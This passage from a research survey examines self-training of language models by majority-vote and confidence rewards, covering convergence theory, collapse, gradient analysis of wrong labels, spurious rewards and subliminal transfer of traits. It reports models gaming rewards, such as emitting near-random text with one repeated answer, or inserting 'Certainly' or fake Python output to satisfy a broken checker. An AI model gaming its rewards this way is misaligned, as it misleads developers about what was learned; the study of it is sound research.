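He and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, sharpening eventually puts all the probability on the answer that won the first vote. The lines of reasoning that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities.

One assumption is that the same answer wins every vote. Another concerns the size of real updates, which cover only a fraction η of the distance to the full optimum. Writing α for e^(1/β), each update changes the remaining gap to certainty as follows:

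1 − p_new = (1 − p) × [1 − η(α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p)].

If η never falls below some fixed positive value, the bracket stays below a fixed number smaller than 1, because p only rises. The gap then shrinks to zero at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

The theorem in the main text assumes only that p rises at every step. That isn't enough, because p could follow the sequence 0.6, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on, which rises forever without passing 0.7. The proof in the appendix supplies the missing condition by putting a lower limit on η.

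The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. He and colleagues use the current model as the reference at each step, so the penalty slows the movement but never stops it. If the original model were the fixed reference and β were 1, the optimum would stay at 0.80 however long training lasted. With a very small β, such as 0.001, the optimum would be practically 1 even with that fixed reference.

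*PowerFlow* (2026) proves that the model converges to a single answer when each answer receives its average reward over all possible votes. The proof does not need to assume that no odd vote ever occurs, but it does not cover real training, which uses sampled votes.

He and colleagues checked their assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. On every problem, the leading answer started with between 7% and 15% of the samples, reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps, and never changed. Their ordinary training runs use only eight samples per vote, so it is much safer to assume that the leading answer will stay the same when its lead is clear than when the vote is close.

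He et al. tested the wider claim that other rewards based on the model's own confidence also sharpen, using 25 runs that each trained on a single problem. The reward was the average log-probability of the words the model wrote, with no vote. They judged correctness by the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. Three runs changed whether that answer was correct. On the two problems that went from wrong to right, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's answer was wrong at first. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong. So always picking the most probable next word can lead to a different answer from the one in the highest-reward sample, and training strengthens the preference that the reward measures. Three changes in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate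 anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

### The early gains

If training only sharpened a model's answers to each question separately, the model could end up no more accurate than its first round of votes. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. It uses test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without using the answers. For each question, the method samples 64 responses, takes a vote, and trains on 32 of them. The table shows accuracy before and after training on each test. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

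| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the first model improved almost as much as it did when it trained on the correct answers to the same questions. After training on AMC, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gave single answers that were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its original majority votes. Many votes must therefore have changed from wrong to right. Under the single-question theory, a wrong majority answer can't become right once it is stable, so training on some questions must have helped the model with others.

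Part of what carried over was probably a habit of finishing answers properly. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, fewer than at the middle level of difficulty, and its responses to them averaged 2,339 tokens. After training on those problems alone, it solved 71% of them and averaged 624 tokens. Rambling or badly formatted answers could explain such a low starting score on the easiest problems, while arithmetic difficulty can't. On the hardest problems the gain was much smaller, from 22% to 39%. He and colleagues cite earlier work that also attributes early gains to learning the right output format.

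Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the first majority votes were correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the incorrect majority answer and so correctly received a reward of 0.

However, the 92% is only slightly better than a rule that gives 0 to every sample. The model began with about 13% of its AIME answers correct, so that rule would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When errors are scattered, a wrong vote does less damage, because a wrong answer that few samples share gets only a small boost.

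### The later decline

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on larger sets of questions. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 samples per vote, and measured accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. With two of their three training sets, majority voting reached about the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. The third, DAPO, is a harder collection of about 17,000 problems. Accuracy there rose just as fast at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

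The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at the same moment. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Repeating one answer earns the maximum reward because the samples always agree. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier sets also ended in a collapse.

Training was much more stable when the labels came from a frozen checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that no longer changes. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, stored the majority answers, and rewarded the student for matching them. The student performed about as well as it did with live votes, and it did not collapse. The stored labels contain all the original model's mistakes, but they differ from question to question, so a student that gave the same answer to every question would receive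 very little reward. The result suggests that updating the votes during training added little accuracy in this case.

Stopping early and training on easier problems also helped. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to show when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three full passes, even when the researchers picked the easy problems without known answers, using the share of samples that gave the majority answer.

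He et al. saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training on majority answers matched or beat training on correct answers in three competition tests. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty β and the number of samples per vote, and nearly every setting ended in decline. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Small training sets were an exception, which a theory that treats each question separately can't explain.

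The timing of collapse depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked examples of reasoning, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using a short voting run to choose which model to train, which takes less than a fifth as many tokens. The test does need correct answers, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones.

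### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Training can also reward a model for confidence, without a vote. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence-based rewards on the same model and data, tuning each separately.

| Reward | What it measures | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whether the final answer matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | How far the model's next-token predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely | Slow decline |
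| Probability | The probabilities of all the response's tokens, multiplied together | Very short responses |
| Average log-probability | The average log-probability of the response's tokens | Repetition |
| Token entropy | How narrowly the model spreads its next-token predictions, on average | Repetition |

The way each reward is calculated explains why it fails. Multiplying token probabilities penalises length. A ten-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of 0.11, while a 100-token response at 0.9 per token has a probability of 0.00003. The short response therefore receives about 4,000 times the reward, even though the model assigned a lower probability to each of its tokens.

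Averaging removes that penalty but rewards padding. Suppose a 50-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for 150 more tokens, each almost certain at −0.01, the average rises to −0.13. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so neither shortening nor padding a solution raises the reward by itself. Training on self-certainty also remained stable for a full pass through the data, which He and colleagues attribute to it pushing the model less strongly than maximising probability directly.

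The padding example also shows a gap in the general version of the sharpening theory. He et al. sketch a proof for most confidence rewards that assumes a more probable response always earns a higher reward. This assumption can fail when rewards are averaged. The padded response is less probable than the original (a total log-probability of −26.5 versus −25), but it has a higher average. For these rewards, the theory correctly predicts that the model will become more confident, but not what it will become confident about.

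Voting may not always be the better choice. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained three models for two passes through about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged their scores over eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Token entropy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 29.2% | 31.5% |
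| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 47.1% | 53.5% |

Training on the majority answer did better on the two Qwen models and worse on the Llama model, where it was barely better than no training. Training on correct labels did best every time.

### When the correct answer vanishes from the vote

A wrong majority does lasting damage once the model stops producing the correct answer, because later votes can't select it. GRPO's reward rescaling makes this more likely. If a share v of the samples agrees with the majority, each of those samples gets a rescaled reward of √((1 − v)/v), and each of the others gets −√(v/(1 − v)). In a group of 32 that splits evenly, these rewards are 1 and −1. When 31 agree and one doesn't, they are 0.18 and −5.6. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this imbalance as a cause of collapse under majority voting. If the one differing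 sample is correct, it gets the largest penalty just before the correct answer disappears. Once all 32 agree, the rescaled rewards are zero and training on the question no longer changes the model.

The majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was, since a 17 to 15 split produces the same label as a 31 to 1 split. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of samples to one winner can't add information about which answers are correct and usually discards some.

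In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training to see when correct answers disappear. Across three models and two tests, the models already reliably solved 44.5% of problems before training. They learned to solve another 0.7% that they had previously failed, and got worse at 21.6%. The decline was largest in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got worse at 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

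The reported size of these losses is hard to accept. On the problems where the Llama model got worse, its accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points. A fall that large on more than half of the problems would lower the overall score by about 34 points, and no large group of problems improved. Yet Lin and colleagues report that the model's MATH-500 score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures must come from different measurements, so the problem counts are better evidence that losses occur than of how large they are.

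Among the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the correct answer received about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Some decline was inevitable, since Lin and colleagues chose these problems because they ended badly. But the high starting figure shows that the correct answer could still win the vote on many of them early in training, a period Lin and colleagues call the correct-answer extinction window. Problems that went wrong rarely recovered.

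They also propose a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while the votes are still shifting between answers and drops once they settle, before test accuracy visibly falls. But a drop alone doesn't show whether the votes have settled on right or wrong answers.

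The remedy reduces rewards while the most common answer to a problem keeps changing, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems where a contested vote has since settled. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 24.1% with ordinary voting to 29.2% for the Llama model, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method works best when a model initially answers 30 to 70% of questions correctly. Its settings may also need tuning for each dataset, which is difficult when the training questions have no known answers.

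Du and colleagues instead change how the winner is chosen. After an ordinary vote, they briefly train a temporary copy of the model to avoid its most confident words, then take a second vote from the copy. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, a kind of average that stays low if either share is low. A wrong answer with 60% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17, so it loses to a correct answer with 30% of both, which scores 0.30. The average over the eight tests rose from 27.8% to 31.4% for the Llama model but only from 50.2% to 50.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The second vote helps when a wrong answer loses support after the temporary training, but a misconception that survives the training would win both votes.

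A simpler idea is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang add a term of strength c to their model that pulls all answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, the answer that starts out most likely almost always takes over if c is below 0.1, and all answers end up equally likely if c is above about 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. At c = 0.09, the leading answer ends with 91% of the probability and the other nine with 1% each. A correct answer that started a close second ends at the same 1% as answers the model hardly ever gave. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a correct answer available but cannot overturn a wrong majority.

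Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse, and more questions had at least one correct answer among 32 samples. The accuracy of a single answer was lower than with ordinary voting, so the extra correct answers are useful only to a developer who has another way to identify them.

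## Why wrong labels sometimes cancel and sometimes add up

Rewarding a model's confidence in wrong answers can still improve its answers to other questions. He et al. picked six mathematics problems on which a model's most confident samples were mostly wrong, and trained the model on each problem separately, rewarding confidence. The most confident answers to the training problems stayed mostly wrong, but the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This is surprising because a majority vote adds no information about a single question, so training on a wrong vote should only entrench the mistake.

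They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the most frequent of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the correct answers, but scores on two mathematics competitions outside the training set had risen.

### One update for many questions

A model uses the same weights for every question. In each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each question in the batch, which is the direction in which that question's rewards would move the weights. It then adds the gradients together and moves the weights once.

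In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang measured how much a question's own gradient contributes to the change in its answers. The share was between 0.09% and 0.38% on two Qwen3 models with 64 or 128 questions in a batch, and 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64. These figures understate the contribution because the measure grows with the square of the step, so a step one tenth as long produces about a hundredth of the change. In proportion to step length, the share is roughly 3 to 9%, which is still small enough for the other questions to determine how the model changes.

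The combined update from all the votes usually moves the model toward correct answers, even on questions where the majority is wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct sample. The combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions.

The effect also appeared on questions outside the training set. Of 134 hard test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 (20%) had a correct one, compared with the 7% that would change through resampling alone. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

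### Shrinkage and misdirection

To see when wrong labels do harm, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the update that correct labels would have produced on the same samples:

vote update = (1 − β) × correct update + M,

where M is at right angles to the correct update. They call β shrinkage and M misdirection. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection sends the model somewhere else.

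The size of M depends on how the errors add up. Suppose that B vectors all have length s and that the average cosine between two of them is ρ. (A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) The squared length of their sum is

B s² + B(B − 1) s² ρ.

The B terms on the left come from multiplying each vector by itself, and the B(B − 1) terms on the right come from the pairs. If ρ is zero, the length of the sum grows as the square root of B, as in a random walk. If ρ is positive, it eventually grows in proportion to B.

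Correct gradients share a direction, because a change that helps with one problem often helps with others. The average cosine between them was 0.022 on questions where Qwen3-4B-Base already had a correct majority. The table shows the length of M relative to the correct update, assuming a cosine of 0.02 between correct gradients and 40% wrong labels, each with an error as long as a correct gradient.

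| Questions per batch | Errors unrelated | Errors also aligned at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

A larger batch cancels out unrelated errors, however common they are, but not shared ones. In the same way, more items couldn't correct the accuracy estimates when labellers shared errors.

The errors of majority voting were nearly unrelated. In the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between them was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. The summed errors grew as the square root of the batch size, while the correct signal grew faster.

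### The direction of the update

Comparing the direction of two updates takes some care, since the choice of questions adds noise to both. Even two updates from correct labels, computed on separate halves of the questions, had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. Wilson and colleagues therefore divide out the noise:

corrected cosine = X / √(YZ).

Here X compares votes on one half with correct labels on the other, Y compares correct labels across the halves, and Z compares votes across the halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the estimate is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. The estimates for all five models (three Qwen and two Llama) lie between 1.00 and 1.01.

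That is strong evidence for Qwen3-1.7B, where the 95% interval runs from 0.988 to 1.006. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the interval goes as low as 0.92, which would mean an angle of about 23 degrees.

The comparison also leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong or always gets right, because correct labels give no gradient on them, though votes often do. When Wilson and colleagues put those questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine stayed near 1, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the correct update. So the average update points in nearly the right direction, but a single step can still differ substantially from the correct one.

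Deliberately corrupted labels show the difference between the number of errors and their pattern. Suppose that each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips at random with probability ε. Its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε.

The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the constant ε. The expected update is then the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped (ε = 0.3), the expected update has 0.4 times the length of the correct one and the same direction.

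Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of labels by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. Training on every question now pushed the model towards shorter answers. The table gives the corrected cosine with the correct update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Estimates slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
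|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Even when 70% of the rewards are right, the length rule moves the model slightly away from what correct labels would teach.

Full training runs show a similar contrast. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add decimal numbers and corrupted the program that checked the answers. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed final accuracy. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low, because the model added the word to mostly sound working and then had little more reward to gain. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur.

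A model's natural mistakes probably lie somewhere between random flips and a fixed rule. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested replacing correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the labels did little harm. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the subject. Replacing 70% did little harm to a Qwen model in mathematics and science, but replacing 50% made both it and a Llama model worse on problems about graphs. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic about label noise, and notes that in practice it is often systematic rather than random.

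### Correct labels still end ahead

Training on votes and training on correct labels led to different results, even if the two push in the same direction on average. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, once with votes and once with correct labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. In a comparison after ten steps, doubling the batch size for training on votes did not clearly close the gap, so noise within a batch is probably not the main reason for it.

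Some of the gap may come from errors that persist from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for correct gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The errors therefore built up a little faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the correct gradients.

Labels also go out of date. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the samples from step 20 with the original model's majority answers, which were nearly as accurate as the current model's (33% right against 35%). The old labels produced only 63% of the correct update, while current votes produced 98%. The frozen labels that Shafayat and colleagues used to prevent collapse seem to have the same drawback, but a smaller update in roughly the right direction mostly means slower learning, which a developer may well accept in return for stability.

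### A bias that every question feeds

The runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lasted 26 steps, whereas the collapses described by He and colleagues and by Shafayat and colleagues mostly took hundreds. Ding suggests how a shared error could grow from almost nothing over that many steps.

Ding's model has N questions with two possible answers each. The logit of question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone and v is common to all of them. The shared part could be a preference for a certain number or a habit of formatting, and λ sets how strongly it affects each answer. Training spreads its steps over the N questions, so each uᵢ moves at the rate F(zᵢ)/N, where F is the single-question push from voting. The shared v collects pushes from all the questions. With time measured in units of the learning rate, the two effects combine to give

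rate of change of zᵢ = F(zᵢ)/N + λ² × (average of F over all questions).

More questions slow the first term but leave the second alone.

Now suppose that half the questions lean towards one answer with logit a, and half towards the other with logit −a. Their pushes on v cancel exactly. Add a small common shift w, and the average push becomes

½[F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a)w,

where F′ is the slope of F. The shift therefore grows at the rate λ²F′(a)w, while the questions become more certain at the rate F(a)/N. Dividing one rate by the other removes time:

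d(ln w)/da = λ²N × F′(a)/F(a).

The right-hand side is λ²N times the slope of ln F, so it is easy to add up. The shift grows until F reaches its maximum F*, which is about 0.096 with three samples per vote. By then, it has multiplied by

(F*/F(a))^(λ²N).

Past that point, where each leading answer has about 79% of the probability, F′ is negative and the shift shrinks again. The outcome is a race between each question's growing certainty and the growing bias. If the bias starts at size δ, it overturns the answers of the opposing half once it has grown to about 1. Setting δ times the growth factor equal to 1 gives the critical number of questions:

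N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F(a))).

Take a = 0.5, which gives each leading answer 62% of the probability, with λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. Then F(a) is about 0.0576, ln(F*/F(a)) is 0.514, and

N = 4.605 / (0.04 × 0.514) ≈ 224.

With 32 questions, the bias only doubles before the answers settle. With 128, it grows 14-fold, and with 512, it would grow about 37,000-fold if nothing stopped it, so every question ends with the same answer.

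The formula gives the correct form of the threshold, but not its exact value. Solving the same equations without the approximations gives about 175 questions. Simulations with real sampling and voting collapse at about 126 questions, based on the constant Ding fitted to many settings, or at about 100, based on the result for λ = 0.2 itself. In the simulations the initial bias comes from chance, so a developer can't choose δ. Above the threshold, the model's agreement with itself reached 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. When all the questions started beyond the 79% point, their answers never changed, even with ten times as much training.

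### The number of questions in real training

He and colleagues had already found a threshold of this kind in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes for 600 steps, using between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds.

The value λ = 0.2 is illustrative and nobody has measured it in a language model, so the fact that 224 lies between 128 and 512 is not a confirmation. At λ = 0.1 the same formula gives 896, which is outside that range.

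He et al. suggest another explanation, that a model trained on few problems memorises isolated answers, while training on many problems forces it to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. This result fits Ding's account about equally well, because a bias that affects every answer is also a change in general behaviour.

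The way language models collapse is better evidence for a shared bias. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on votes and counted the different final answers in each batch. The number dropped sharply just as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave one answer across whole batches. Their remedy still rewards agreement but applies the update only to the reasoning and formatting around the final answer, not to the words of the answer itself. Training then stayed stable on three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over nine tests was 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for ordinary voting at its best point and 43.9% for training on correct labels. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the votes, so these averages don't show how much blocking the update on the answer contributed.

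Ding tested the shared direction more cleanly in a very small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to decide whether the first three or the last three of six digits had the larger sum. One version of the network processed each input in both orders and subtracted one result from the other, so any change that raised the output for every input cancelled out.

| Version of the network | Runs that collapsed |
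|---|---|
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Shared direction added back strongly | 335 of 336 |
| Ordinary network | 190 of 252 |

The least confident ordinary networks often collapsed even with few questions. In a more confident one, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more.

The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured each network before training and used a simulation to predict whether most of its runs would collapse at each number of questions. The predictions were right 71% of the time, while predicting collapse every time would have been right 73% of the time. The simulation ranked runs by risk fairly well, but it predicted that 46% of them would collapse when 71% did. For one confident network, the theory predicted that the shared bias could barely grow, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Changes in the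 coupling between questions during training explain some of these failures, but not that one.

To stop the network from giving the same answer to every question, Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. The network did start using both answers, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on an arbitrary rule that happened to split the questions evenly. Varied answers therefore don't guarantee that a loop is healthy.

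### Two stages of the same process?

The two accounts may describe different stages of training, which would resolve most of their apparent disagreement about whether voting errors share a direction. In Ding's model, the shared push is proportional to the existing bias. With a = 0.5 and a bias of 0.01, the shared push is about a sixtieth of the push on each question, and it creates an average cosine of at most 0.0003 between two questions' updates. Wilson and colleagues found cosines about that large for random rewards, so their method could not have detected a bias this small. Errors can therefore cancel almost perfectly at the start of a run that later collapses.

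The errors built up slightly faster than expected over nine steps, which could be an early sign of such a bias but could also have other causes. Measuring the errors in a run that continues until collapse would test this directly.

Wilson and colleagues recommend drawing fresh and varied questions so that errors don't repeat, while Ding's formula implies that a larger set of questions raises the risk of drift. Both could be right, depending on the length of the run. Qwen3-4B-Base trained for 26 steps of 256 questions, which covered less than a quarter of its 29,000 problems, and variety helps errors cancel over a run that short. Over a long run, the same variety leaves the answer to each question uncertain for longer, which gives a shared bias time to grow. Larger batches offer little protection against this, since a batch 16 times as large only roughly doubled the critical number of questions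 in Ding's simulations.

### What a gain proves

Rising scores are also weaker evidence about the quality of labels than they seem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured how its accuracy on MATH-500 changed from the initial 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Original model's majority answers | 27.1 |
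| Only its wrong majority answers | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip, regardless of whether they were correct, produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. With such rewards, Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions, though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, and 61% of those were right, a far higher rate than for solutions in ordinary language. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share with code to about 96%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

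The pushes from random rewards cancel on average, so it is less clear why they should strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that discards a push once a word's probability has moved too far in one step. The remaining pushes no longer cancel exactly, and they favour what the model already tends to do. Runs without clipping did not improve steadily, although some got better or worse by chance.

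*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test questions that the model had already seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that earlier exposure to the test questions caused the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards also affected OLMo and Llama models, and that the effects depended heavily on the prompt and the starting model.

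More than one of these explanations could be true, and in all of them the model learns no mathematics from the reward. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new reward on several model families and running a meaningless reward alongside it as a control. The gains from 32 wrongly labelled problems need the same control because they also came from a Qwen model and could partly reflect habits the model already had. This objection applies less to the gradient measurements, because they compare directions instead of scores, include two Llama models, and showed no consistent agreement between a random reward and correct labels.

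## Changing which model writes the data and which model learns

Training with random rewards improved a Qwen model but mostly did not help Llama and OLMo models, so the result depends on the model as well as the training procedure. Several groups have studied this by keeping the procedure fixed and changing the model that generates the data, the model that learns from it, or the learning model's starting weights.

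### One student, four generators

Alemohammad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text that four different models wrote from an empty prompt. The corpora were equal in size and the training settings never changed. From most to least helpful, the generators were:

1. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the student itself
2. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series
3. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model that its developers trained differently
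4. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from another company

Text from LLaMA often made the student worse, especially at mathematics, code and general knowledge. The ranking was clearest in reasoning and code, and less clear on multiple-choice comprehension tests.

The generator's ability can't explain this order, since the weakest Qwen model came first. To test whether Qwen text is better for any student, the researchers also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B. LLaMA did no better than it had after training on its own text, and it did worse on two multiple-choice tests. However, this reverse test could show little difference, because LLaMA made only modest gains on its own text, all of them on comprehension tests, and ordinary public text often worked as well or better.

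How much a student learns from a text does not seem to depend only on the probability it already assigns to that text. At a sampling temperature of 1.25, Qwen2.5-0.5B assigned almost the same probability to its own text and to LLaMA's, with average negative log-likelihoods of 9.10 and 9.01 per token (lower means more probable). Yet the student's reasoning improved when it trained on its own text and stayed flat or got worse when it trained on LLaMA's.

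These values are very high. A score of 9.10 is equivalent to an even choice among about 9,000 tokens, so much of both corpora must have been close to random. Averaging over such text could hide large differences in the readable parts. The result rules out average likelihood as an explanation, but not every measure based on likelihood.

Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that text helps when it is compatible with the student, meaning that its updates strengthen abilities the student already has. They infer this from the ranking and did not measure the updates. The four generators also differ in size and training, and the full ranking comes from a single student. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) suggests a more exact version of the idea, because its analysis of a student's first gradient includes a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how well the teacher's internal features align with the student's.

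Evidence from ordinary distillation is mixed. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends a teacher from the student's own model family, after a Gemma student improved substantially when switched to a Gemma teacher. But in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a model that writes proofs about computer programs solved 39% of test tasks after learning from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 15% after learning from the weaker o4-mini. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's strength matters more when the student has to learn something new, while its compatibility with the student matters more when training only brings out what the student already knows.

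### Better scores, less memorised text

Self-training can also make a model forget passages it had memorised. Alemohammad and colleagues gave two Pythia models the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages from their pretraining data and counted how many passages the models continued exactly, before and after training on their own unprompted text.

| Model and material | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
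| Pythia-1B, ordinary text | 184 | near zero | about 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B, ordinary text | 540 | 34 | about 94% |
| Pythia-1B, code | 1,900 | 950 | about half |
| Pythia-6.9B, code | 2,660 | 1,390 | about half |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of over 95%, therefore applies only to the smaller model on ordinary text. All these results come from the higher of two learning rates. At the lower rate, the larger model's recall hardly changed.

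At the higher learning rate, Pythia-6.9B gained about 2.5 percentage points on a science test while its recall of memorised passages fell, so the gain did not come from rehearsing those passages. It is less clear that the self-generated text caused the forgetting, because there was no matched run on text from another source, and any training at that learning rate might have had a similar effect.

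### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If text that is close to random can help one student and not another, the student may be learning from something other than the text's meaning. In 2025, a group led by Alex Cloud found a clear case of this and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy also came to prefer owls.

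Cloud's group explained this with a gradient argument. Let θ₀ be the weights that generator and student share at the start, and let θ₀ + Δ be the generator's weights after a small training step that strengthens the trait. For an unrelated input x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The generator's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

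s = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ,

with the sum running over the inputs. The overlap between this movement and the generator's own change is

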